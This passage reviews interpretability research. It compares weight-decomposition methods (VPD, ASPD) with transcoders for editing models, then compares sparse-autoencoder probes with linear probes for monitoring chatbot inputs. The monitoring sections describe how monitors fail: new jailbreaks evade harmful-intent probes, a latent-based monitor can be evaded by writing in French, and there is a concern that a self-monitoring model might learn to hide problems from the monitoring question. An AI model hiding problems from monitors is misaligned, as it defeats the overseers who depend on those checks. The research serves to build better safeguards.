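Active parts are hard to count fairly because a cross-layer latent writes to several layers, while a weight component belongs to one matrix and every MLP layer has two matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues counted active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. By all three measures, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity.

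However, the test favours VPD. Unlike a standard transcoder, VPD trains on the model's final predictions, which is close to what the test measures. VPD also trained on about 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps of 64 texts, each 512 tokens long), compared with 500 million for each transcoder.

To remove the first difference, Bushnaq and colleagues retrained the transcoders on the final predictions. With every layer replaced, they had to choose whether to give each transcoder the original model's clean activation or the activation that earlier transcoders had already distorted. A third option is to replace only one layer at a time. A transcoder that computed what its layer computes would do about equally well in all three set-ups. The table shows how much the loss rose for per-layer transcoders; cross-layer transcoders followed the same pattern.

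| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on distorted inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 in all three set-ups | 0.32–0.42 in all three set-ups |

With 16 active latents per layer, transcoders trained and tested on clean inputs raise the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD, but they fail badly when the inputs change. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for one pattern of errors instead of learning what each layer does. By contrast, a masked VPD model still runs the original architecture with a subset of its weights, and it was trained with many partial deletions.

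This stability matters more than sparsity for editing a model, because a deletion changes the inputs of every later layer, and an explanation that holds for only one kind of input won't predict the result. Stability matters less for steering, which normally leaves the original layers in place. The comparison also leaves out attention, which VPD decomposes. According to *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, transcoders and SAEs have struggled with attention.

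### Readability and the number of live components

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the parts make sense to a reader with intruder detection, in which a language model sees several excerpts that activate a component and must pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. VPD's components scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on final predictions, but only when the researchers ignored tokens where a component's causal importance was below 0.1. Without that filter, the scores were much lower.

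The filter is defensible because it barely changes the model's loss, which is 2.95 when only components with an importance above 0.1 are kept and 2.94 when everything above 0 is kept. Anyone who reads VPD components to decide what to delete should apply the same cut-off. They should also look at positive and negative values of $v_c \cdot x$ separately. In some decompositions, a component seemed to have one function when the value was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative, so deleting the component would remove both.

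VPD did better than transcoders on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the usual 38,912 components and counted those active at least once per million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while reconstruction and sparsity hardly changed. (The main run's figure of about 10,000 live components uses a looser threshold.) Transcoders used nearly all their latents, whether the dictionary had 4,000 or 32,000. So the size of a VPD decomposition seems to reflect something about the model, rather than mostly the researcher's choice as with transcoders.

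A second check favors VPD even more but is weaker evidence. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the large one, a sign that the large dictionary had split them. For VPD, the figure was 2.7%. A close match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions. VPD components often have no match that close even when two runs differ only in their random seed, and a component with no match can't count as split.

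### What VPD's error figures mean for a deletion

The VPD paper reports pretraining compute recovered, which is the percentage of the original training compute that had been used when the model's loss equaled the masked model's. With every component fully on but the residual component left out, VPD recovers 82%. With the random masks from VPD's training, it recovers only 27%, even though the masked loss of 2.84 is just 0.13 above the intact model's, because loss falls slowly late in training. Keeping only the components with nonzero importance recovers 12%, and keeping only those above 0.5 recovers 8%.

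The only figure Bushnaq and colleagues found to compare with this is 10%, for an SAE with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, and they warn that the two figures may not be directly comparable. A higher figure also isn't always better. They say that if training rewarded it, VPD could reproduce the output almost perfectly from the important components alone, without the decomposition describing the model any better.

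Deleting a component subtracts it from the original matrix and keeps everything else, including the residual, so the edited model starts from full performance and these percentages don't describe it. But components with zero importance still matter collectively, since switching all of them off raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94. A deletion may therefore have small effects on texts where its predicted effect is zero. Knowledge that somebody wants to erase may also survive in components that aren't on the list.

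How bad can the effects get? To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues ran longer versions of VPD's adversarial mask search on a batch of 128 texts. They measured the damage with the KL divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

where $P_i$ is the probability the original model gives to token $i$ and $Q_i$ is the probability the masked model gives it.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
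|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the masked model's probabilities for the tokens the original predicts are too low by a factor of about 2.3, as a geometric average. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of less than 11. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore far worse than this uniform model, although the search has only changed components that supposedly don't matter.

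Someone who deletes three components after reading their descriptions is unlikely to hit on such a combination. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest judging robustness by the deletions people would realistically make, rather than aiming for complete robustness. The risk grows with the number of components deleted, and grows further if an optimiser chooses them. A procedure that uses gradients to pick which 500 components to delete is searching over masks, and may exploit the same weakness. In either case, it is sensible to measure the divergence that the actual deletion causes on a large sample of unrelated text, and to check the worst tokens as well as the average.

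VPD's components also vary with the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five different seeds, matched each component to its closest counterpart in another run, and averaged the cosine similarities. Write directions scored 0.48 and read directions 0.52, compared with about 0.13 for untrained components. Whole components agreed less well, at 0.28, because the cosine between two rank-1 matrices is the product of the cosines for their read and write directions. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained on final predictions scored slightly lower than VPD's directions, at 0.44 and 0.35, while ordinary ones scored much higher, at 0.81 and 0.61.

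Some of this disagreement is harmless. If an operation needs two rank-1 pieces, only their sum is fixed, and each run can divide it differently. Grouping the pieces into clusters should solve that problem, but it raises the similarity only to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune the clustering carefully, and they also doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. Still, one run isn't enough to identify "the" component that stores a fact. It is safer to train a second decomposition, choose the components again from scratch, and compare how deleting each set changes the model's outputs. If the effects agree, differences between the vectors matter little.

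None of these figures would reveal a backup mechanism. VPD favours short explanations, so if either of two mechanisms is enough to produce a behaviour, it may mark one as unimportant. Deleting the other may then leave the behaviour intact. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* proposes a rough check, which is to delete the component once from the full model and once from a version that runs only on the important components. If the deletion barely affects the full model but clearly damages the reduced one, something outside the important components is probably compensating.

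VPD may also have trouble with operations that are always active. In the small model's second attention layer, the two components that make the model attend to recent tokens are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. A comment under *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all were active on every token. This could matter to someone editing a general disposition, such as a tone or a degree of caution, which might be active on nearly every token.

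### Tying each weight component to an activation feature

VPD's designers wrote in May 2026 that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", in a post read out on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). In September, Cao and colleagues tried VPD on larger models, got poor results, and proposed ASPD instead.

In causal terms, a weight component writes to an activation feature if removing the component changes the feature's strength, and reads from a feature if removing the feature changes how much the component is used. Ideally, each component would have such links with only a few features. But with 36,864 features and as many components, there are more than a billion possible pairs to test at every training step, so ASPD matches components to features one to one by construction.

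For each token, ASPD's dictionary turns the residual-stream activation $r$ into latent strengths $s_c$. If the matrix under study receives $x$ and outputs $y = Wx$, ASPD approximates the output by

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \mathbb{1}[s_c > 0]\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

where the bracket is 1 if the latent is active and 0 otherwise. The loss adds the error in rebuilding $r$ to the error in rebuilding $y$, and BatchTopK keeps an average of 32 latents per token. How much a component writes depends on $v_c \cdot x$, not on the strength of its latent.

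A transcoder fits the same formula. Leaving out offsets, a transcoder latent with encoder direction $w_c$ and decoder direction $d_c$ contributes

$$\max(0,\; w_c\cdot x)\,d_c = \mathbb{1}[w_c\cdot x>0]\,(w_c\cdot x)\,d_c$$

The right-hand side is the rank-1 matrix $d_c w_c^{\top}$ with a switch that turns it on or off. So a transcoder is ASPD without the reconstruction of $r$, and it uses the same direction to detect when a component should be on and to read the input. This correspondence holds because Cao and colleagues train their transcoder to imitate a single matrix. An ordinary transcoder imitates a whole MLP layer, so its latents aren't pieces of any one matrix.

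Even for a single matrix, though, the pieces need not add up to $W$. Take the earlier matrix that sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$. One latent can read $(1,0)$ and write $(0,2)$, and a second can read $(-1,0)$ and write $(0,-2)$. The first is on for positive inputs and the second for negative ones, so together they reproduce the operation exactly. But both are the same rank-1 matrix, so subtracting one from $W$ removes the operation, while subtracting both reverses it, sending $(1,0)$ to $(0,-2)$. The two latents could easily have different descriptions, and someone who subtracted both to erase both concepts would reverse the original behaviour instead. VPD guards against this double counting by penalizing the residual, but ASPD and the transcoder have no such penalty.

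### Tests on GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. For the intruder test, a language model judged 200 components per method, with four genuine excerpts and one intruder each time.

The editing test used a separate SAE trained on the matrix's output. The researchers picked one of its features, estimated which components affected it most, and subtracted between 1 and 50 of them from the matrix. They then ran a million tokens through the model and measured localisation, which is the change in the target feature as a share of the change in all features. The ratio in the table is this localisation score divided by the score for random deletions of the same size.

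| Model | Measure | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Intruder score (chance is 0.20) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 small | Localisation relative to random edits | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Intruder score | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Localisation relative to random edits | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Intruder score | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Localisation relative to random edits | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

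VPD's components were unreadable on the two larger models, and many were near-duplicates. On Gemma, the average overlap between the sets of tokens that activate two components was 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. When an edit targeted up to 50 features at once on Qwen, ASPD's ratio rose to 11.1, while VPD's was 0.8. In another test, a judge compared the texts that activate a component with those that activate the feature it affects most. On Qwen, these pairs outscored random pairings by 0.61 points out of a possible 2 for ASPD, 0.64 for the transcoder and 0.17 for VPD.

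The ratios overstate how precise ASPD's edits are. On Qwen its localisation was 0.053, so about 95% of the change fell on untargeted features. Some of that is unavoidable because the score adds up tiny changes across thousands of features. The transcoder scored 0.050 and VPD 0.020. ASPD has a higher ratio than the transcoder mainly because its random deletions are less localised (roughly 0.008 against 0.020). ASPD and the much simpler transcoder were therefore about equally good for editing on Qwen.

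ASPD has also passed a test that doesn't depend on SAE features. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for a circuit that earlier research had mapped. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its S-inhibition head helps the model avoid repeating "John". ASPD found a pair of components that contributed strongly to this head's attention pattern, and deleting the pair from the weights largely suppressed the pattern. It also found components in earlier heads that detect repeated names and feed into the S-inhibition head. The decomposition was coarser than the circuit in places. For example, a component in one head represented "token following a name", where the more specific signal would be "token after John". This is good evidence that ASPD can locate real operations,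 though only for one well-studied behaviour in a small model.

### How far the comparison counts against VPD

Cao and colleagues' VPD runs covered only a single matrix and trained on 2 billion tokens, whereas the designers' own runs used 13 billion. Cao and colleagues also used 24,576 components for the GPT-2 matrix, while VPD's designers used 3,072 for a matrix of the same shape. The designers recommend at most about twice as many components as the model needs, although using four times the usual number did no obvious harm in their own runs. Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity coefficient on all three models, but Bushnaq and colleagues list it among the settings that most often need retuning for a new model.

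Cao and colleagues tried to give VPD a fairer chance. Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised its intruder score on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53, level with the transcoder, but only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. Adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically didn't help. Adding ASPD's local reconstruction error to VPD's loss, together with the 0.1 filter, gave 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen, clearly above chance but well below ASPD. So one bad setting doesn't fully explain the failure. It is less clear whether model size is the cause, because the three tests also differ in matrix type and layer depth.

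The editing score is also biased, probably toward ASPD and the transcoder over VPD. It counts an edit as precise if it changes few SAE features at the matrix's output. ASPD and the transcoder learn from local activations much as that SAE does, so their components are likely to resemble its features. On Qwen, ASPD's encoder even reads the residual stream just after the matrix has written to it. VPD identifies parts that affect the model's final predictions, and those parts may not match any SAE feature. Nobody checked how the scored edits changed the model's answers, which is what someone editing the model cares about.

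A related experiment suggests that VPD's safeguards can make components harder to read and less effective for editing. When Cao and colleagues penalised their transcoder for failing to add up to $W$, its intruder score on Qwen fell from 0.60 to 0.36, while its editing ratio stayed about the same (2.6 against 2.5). On the other two models, the editing ratio fell by about half. For now, anyone editing a model has to choose between ASPD, whose components are easier to read but may not be parts of the matrix, and VPD, whose components add up to the matrix but have been readable only in small models.

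### Scale and cost

Activation dictionaries have been scaled much further than weight components, and anyone who works with a popular open model may not need to train one. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with separate versions for the chat models. The SAEs cover three places in each layer and have between 16,000 and about a million latents. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists published transcoders for Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, though it also argues that many transcoder latents correspond to neurons.

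Producing such a suite takes a lot of storage and compute. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2 and trained over a trillion parameters. Dictionaries that span layers need even more parameters and compute, because each latent has a decoder direction for every layer it writes to. According to McDougall and colleagues, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Compute does too, unless the software skips inactive latents, in which case it grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for models of up to 1 billion parameters, and their crosscoders cover four layers of each model.

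For a small model, VPD takes more compute than training the model did. The importance network has roughly half a billion parameters, about eight times as many as the language model it describes. At six operations per parameter per training token, a common rule of thumb, the importance network alone took about $4\times10^{19}$ operations, against about $2\times10^{19}$ for training the language model on its 52 billion tokens. The repeated runs with masked weights add about as much again. Tuning adds more, since a new model usually needs a new importance penalty and new learning rates for both the decomposition and the adversary. If the ratio held at larger scales, few people outside the leading labs could decompose a large model this way. Targeted decomposition, which covers only chosen inputs, cut the compute to about 7% in one case.

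ASPD takes less compute, partly because it has no adversary. Its full decomposition of GPT-2 small has 442,368 components and ran on four GPUs. For any larger model, published weight components cover only one matrix at a time, and a behaviour worth editing may well involve dozens of matrices.

| Method | Largest model reached | Part of the model covered | Reported data and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
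| SAE | GPT-4 | One layer | 16 million latents |
| SAE, open suite | Gemma 3 27B | Every layer, three places in each | About 110 petabytes stored for the whole Gemma Scope 2 release |
| Transcoder | Gemma 3 27B | Every MLP layer | Part of the same release |
| Crosscoder across layers | Gemma 3 27B | Four layers | Part of the same release; starts from the trained single-layer SAEs |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Gemma-2-2B | MLP layers | Parameters grow with the square of the number of layers |
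| ASPD | Qwen-3-8B | One attention matrix | 2 billion tokens |
| ASPD, whole model | GPT-2 small | All 72 attention and MLP matrices | 2 billion tokens, four graphics processors |
| VPD, by its designers | 67-million-parameter model | All 24 attention and MLP matrices | 13 billion tokens; more compute than training the model |
| VPD, by Cao and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B | One attention matrix, with near-chance readability | 2 billion tokens |
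| Targeted decomposition | 12-layer model, 85 million parameters without embeddings | Only what two short prompts use | 30,000 training steps |
| SPD, by Christensen and Smith | GPT-2 small | Only what two sentences use | Two sentences |

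## Detecting a known concept while the model runs

SAEs have mostly done worse than simple probes in comparisons on more than a hundred datasets, even though monitoring should suit activation dictionaries, since a monitor usually reads a single layer and doesn't change the weights.

### From activations to an alarm

Suppose a company wants to know when users ask its chatbot for help with something harmful. The chatbot already computes activations for every token, so a monitor that reads them adds very little computation.

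The builder has to choose a layer, usually by trying several. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) got its best results about three quarters of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4o, while two studies of Google's Gemma 2 9B chose layer 20 of 42.

A classifier has to give one verdict for a text with many tokens, so its builder also has to decide how to combine the tokens' activations. The simplest option is to use only the last token, where attention may have gathered information from the rest of the text. Another is max-pooling, which takes the highest value of each coordinate over all tokens. Max-pooling suits SAE latents better than raw activations. Suppose a concept's strength on a token is $x_1 - x_2$. One two-token text has the activations $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so the concept is present on its first token. Another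 has $(2,2)$ and $(0,0)$, so the concept is absent. Max-pooling the raw activations gives $(2,2)$ for both texts, and no classifier can tell them apart afterwards. Max-pooling a latent whose strength is $\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$ gives 2 for the first text and 0 for the second.

For raw activations, an attention probe works better. It learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and gives a text the score

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{q\cdot x_{t'}}}$$

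where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines what the probe measures there. With $q = (5,-5)$ and $v = (1,-1)$, the two texts above score about 2 and 0.

The builder then trains a classifier on labelled texts and sets a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Most of the studies below don't set a threshold and instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

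When harmful requests are rare, a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flags is real, even though the monitor's AUROC would be roughly 0.97 or more. For half of its flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500, and a test set with a few thousand harmless examples is too small to measure a rate that low. A company might therefore use the probe, which takes little compute, as a first filter and pass everything it flags to a slower, more careful check. In this example, that check would have to process about 1% of the traffic.

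### Why sparse latents looked promising

An SAE enters the pipeline between the activation and the classifier. The encoder turns each activation into latent strengths $f_i$, and the builder keeps the $k$ latents that differ most between the two classes, measured by

$$D_i = \left|\,\text{mean of } f_i \text{ on harmful texts} \;-\; \text{mean of } f_i \text{ on harmless texts}\,\right|$$

and then fits a logistic regression to those latents alone. The decoder plays no part. With $k=1$, the monitor is just the strength of one latent.

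Latents usually contain less information than the activation, so any advantage from probing them must come from making a good classifier easier to find. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, so with 50 labelled examples it can separate the two classes perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which fail on new text. A probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights and an offset, though choosing the latents can also overfit.

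Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why sparse probes might generalize well by separating the patterns a probe can learn from its training data. Some patterns are noise and disappear on any new example. Others are spurious correlations, which hold throughout the training distribution but fail elsewhere, such as harmful examples that all happen to end in a bracket. The rest is the signal the builder wants. More data removes the noise but leaves the spurious correlations. If latents correspond to the concepts the model uses, a probe restricted to a few of them should find the signal and pick up little else. Sparse probes should then help most when labels are scarce or the test data differ from the training data.

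### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this hope on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took the last token's activation in Gemma 2 9B and encoded it with published SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. Each SAE probe used 16 or 128 of those latents. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained on raw activations.

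With this many methods, some SAE probe will win on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, and tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved test performance. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. This isn't surprising, since sparsity has little to contribute when data are plentiful, so the harder conditions were a better test.

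| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Eight tasks with translated, reworded or harder test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

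Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other two conditions, the practitioner chose SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets at some settings. These probes did well in validation but gave no overall benefit. The core results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had been more hopeful in an earlier post, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the new results "substantially more negative".

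In one of the failures, the task was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a latent described as "mentions of living rooms". This latent alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. The description was accurate but incomplete, because it didn't mention the language. A user could evade a monitor built on such a latent by writing in French.

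They also checked whether the probes had instead relied on irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank each probe's eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the low-ranking ones. In two of the three tasks they tried, this raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. So irrelevant latents were part of the problem, but the relevant ones generalised badly too.

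Better SAEs might give better results. Among eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024, trained on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent probes

The test that Smith and colleagues published in March 2025 is closer to what a company would deploy. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are text added to get past a model's refusals. They counted a harmful request as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

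Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Some of the harmful requests had one of four jailbreaks attached. The researchers also wrapped requests in instructions that made them harmless, such as asking how many words the text contains. The 3,850 test examples for the shifted condition came from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless wrappers. A probe that had only learned to recognise dangerous words, or the style of one jailbreak, should have failed on these examples.

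The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Single latents didn't fit even the training set well. Probes with between 5 and 20 latents were nearly perfect on data like the training data but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little real conversation, so they fine-tuned them on the chat model's own answers, which closed only about half the gap.

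The problem is partly that the SAE discards relevant information. Smith and colleagues compared ordinary linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, using all its latents, with probes trained on the original activation.

| SAE | AUROC lost on familiar test data | AUROC lost on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Published Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After fine-tuning on chat data | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

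A loss of 0.048 lowers the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.95. The probe on the original activation misranks about one in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, while the probe on the reconstruction misranks about one in 20. The loss is almost invisible on familiar data, so anyone who tests a dictionary only on held-out examples of the same kind would miss it.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is right. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary wouldn't help. The dictionary might have missed some of the right concepts or learned them badly. It might also represent spurious cues as neatly as real ones, in which case sparsity wouldn't steer a probe toward the real ones.

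Researchers disagree about how much can be concluded about SAEs from these results. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the results that even with a flawless dictionary, sparse probes might generalise no better than ordinary probes. On this view, the experiment tested the theory that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. A fairer test of interpretability would have a person read the latents and decide which ones the probe may use. Neel Nanda, who led the Google DeepMind team, replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that if linear probes find it and SAEs don't, this counts against SAEs whatever the reason. Marks has a point about the theory, but Nanda's answer is the relevant one for someone choosing a monitor.

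The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though the probing result alone would not have persuaded them. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, including Apollo Research's finding that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes. They said that a big step forward in interpretability should not be this hard to find uses for. They did not give up on SAEs entirely, and Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2.

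### Studies in which SAE probes did well

The most encouraging early evidence came from Anthropic in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, using mostly synthetic data. They gave their SAEs extra biology text during training and max-pooled the latents over each prompt. On the synthetic test sets, the SAE classifiers did as well as linear probes on raw activations or slightly better. The gap was widest on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64 (which represents data as text), where the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for the linear probe. But on a set of human data, raw activations did slightly better. Where the SAE classifier did worse, adding the part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct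 closed the gap, which fits Google DeepMind's finding about lost information. Bricken and colleagues called these results preliminary and described raw activations as a strong baseline.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported that SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-relevant datasets. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, these SAE probes used every latent in the dictionary, recorded only whether each was active, and combined latents from many tokens, while the baselines used a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried recording only whether latents were active and found no significant benefit.

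Tillman and Mossing used a much larger model, GPT-4o, and an SAE with about half a million latents. Their tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat a plain linear probe on the last token. The exception was film reviews when labels were scarce, apparently because the last token already contains most of the sentiment and the other tokens add noise.

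But they also tested a rival method, prompted probing, which the earlier comparisons had left out. The monitor appends a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, runs the model on it, and applies a linear probe to the last token of the question. The question prompts the model to collect the relevant information in one place. It was the best method when labels were scarce and did about as well as the SAE when they were plentiful. It also generalised at least as well as a plain probe in all four of their tests on unfamiliar data. In two of those tests, SAE probes generalised worse than plain probes that had scored the same on familiar data.

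Prompted probing requires an extra run of the model, though a builder with many categories to check can process the text once and add only a short question for each. Tillman and Mossing also worry that a future model monitoring its own outputs might learn to hide problems in them when given the monitoring question. A probe that only reads activations from the original run can't give the model this cue. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best methods.

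The clearest case of an SAE monitor in production is at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that the company can filter them out. A separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message, and a classifier on its SAE latents labels every token. The monitor had to work on real messages, but for privacy reasons Goodfire could train only on synthetic ones, in English and Japanese.

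The SAE probes lost much less accuracy than raw-activation probes when moved from synthetic to real messages. Attention probes came closer to the SAE probes but still did worse. The SAE probes also did better when Goodfire corrupted some of the training labels, but they had no advantage on English text alone. The system was 10 to 500 times cheaper than using large language models of comparable accuracy. Prompting Llama 3.1 8B directly gave an F1 score (which combines missed items and false alarms) of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe on the same model. Most of that last gap is an argument for probes in general, since a raw-activation probe has the same cost advantage.

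Goodfire sells interpretability tools and is describing its own product here, but it reports that a smaller language model, DeBERTa, fine-tuned on the same synthetic data, found as many items as the SAE probe when the match had to be exact, and more when a partial match was enough. Goodfire says that in some settings people should simply fine-tune. It argues for probes because a company can keep adding new ones to the same small model at almost no extra running cost, without changing how the existing ones behave.

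### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Tokens used by the SAE probe | Strongest rival tested | Result for the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 varied tasks | Last; all in one experiment | Best of five classifiers; attention probe | No average gain, and often worse on shifted data |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | All, or one fixed token | Linear probe | Worse on new jailbreaks |
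| Bricken and colleagues | Bioweapons prompts | All | Linear probe | Better on translated and encoded text, slightly worse on human data |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Safety-relevant datasets | All | Single-token probe | Better |
| Tillman and Mossing | Moderation, false answers, sentiment | All | Prompted probe | Usually better than a plain probe, no better than a prompted one |
| Goodfire | Personal data | Each separately | Fine-tuned DeBERTa | Better than other probes, equal to or worse than DeBERTa |

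Much of the disagreement comes from how the probes combine tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by rerunning part of their comparison. When both sides used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes won on 19.6% when they could max-pool over all tokens and the baseline still used only the last one. Adding attention probes to the baselines lowered this to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from using more of the text. Bricken and colleagues did max-pool their raw activations as well, but as the two-text example shows, this can destroy the information a probe needs. Tillman and Mossing also found that max-pooling made raw probes worse, and they didn't test an attention probe, so their result can't show that the SAE itself helped.

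Pooling doesn't fully explain why results on translated prompts differ. Bricken and colleagues found that SAE classifiers handled translated prompts better, Kantamneni and colleagues found the reverse in the living-room task, and Tillman and Mossing found that pooled SAE probes trained on English generalised relatively badly to other languages. The biology text in the training data for Anthropic's dictionaries may have helped, since latents for a subject can only be as good as the data on it. Nobody has tested this by training dictionaries that differ only in that data and comparing them on the same shifts. Until someone does, it would be rash to expect an SAE monitor to generalise to a new language.

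The Rakuten result is harder to attribute to a weak baseline, because Goodfire also tried extensively tuned attention probes. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from those of earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in those studies. Its SAE had only eight times as many latents as the activation has coordinates, while earlier work mostly used 32 times, so it may have split concepts less finely. The task was to label individual tokens rather than whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. These are all guesses, but they suggest that an SAE is worth trying when the only training data are synthetic, the deployment data look quite different, and a suitable dictionary is available or worth training. For a whole-prompt monitor with a few hundred decent labels, a linear or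 attention probe is the better starting point.

### Using latents to check the training data

Even the critics found that SAEs helped them notice faults in their data. When Smith and colleagues first looked for latents that distinguished HarmBench from Alpaca, one of the best responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. A probe trained on that data could have learned to treat anything phrased as a question as safe. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before running their comparison, so an SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score.

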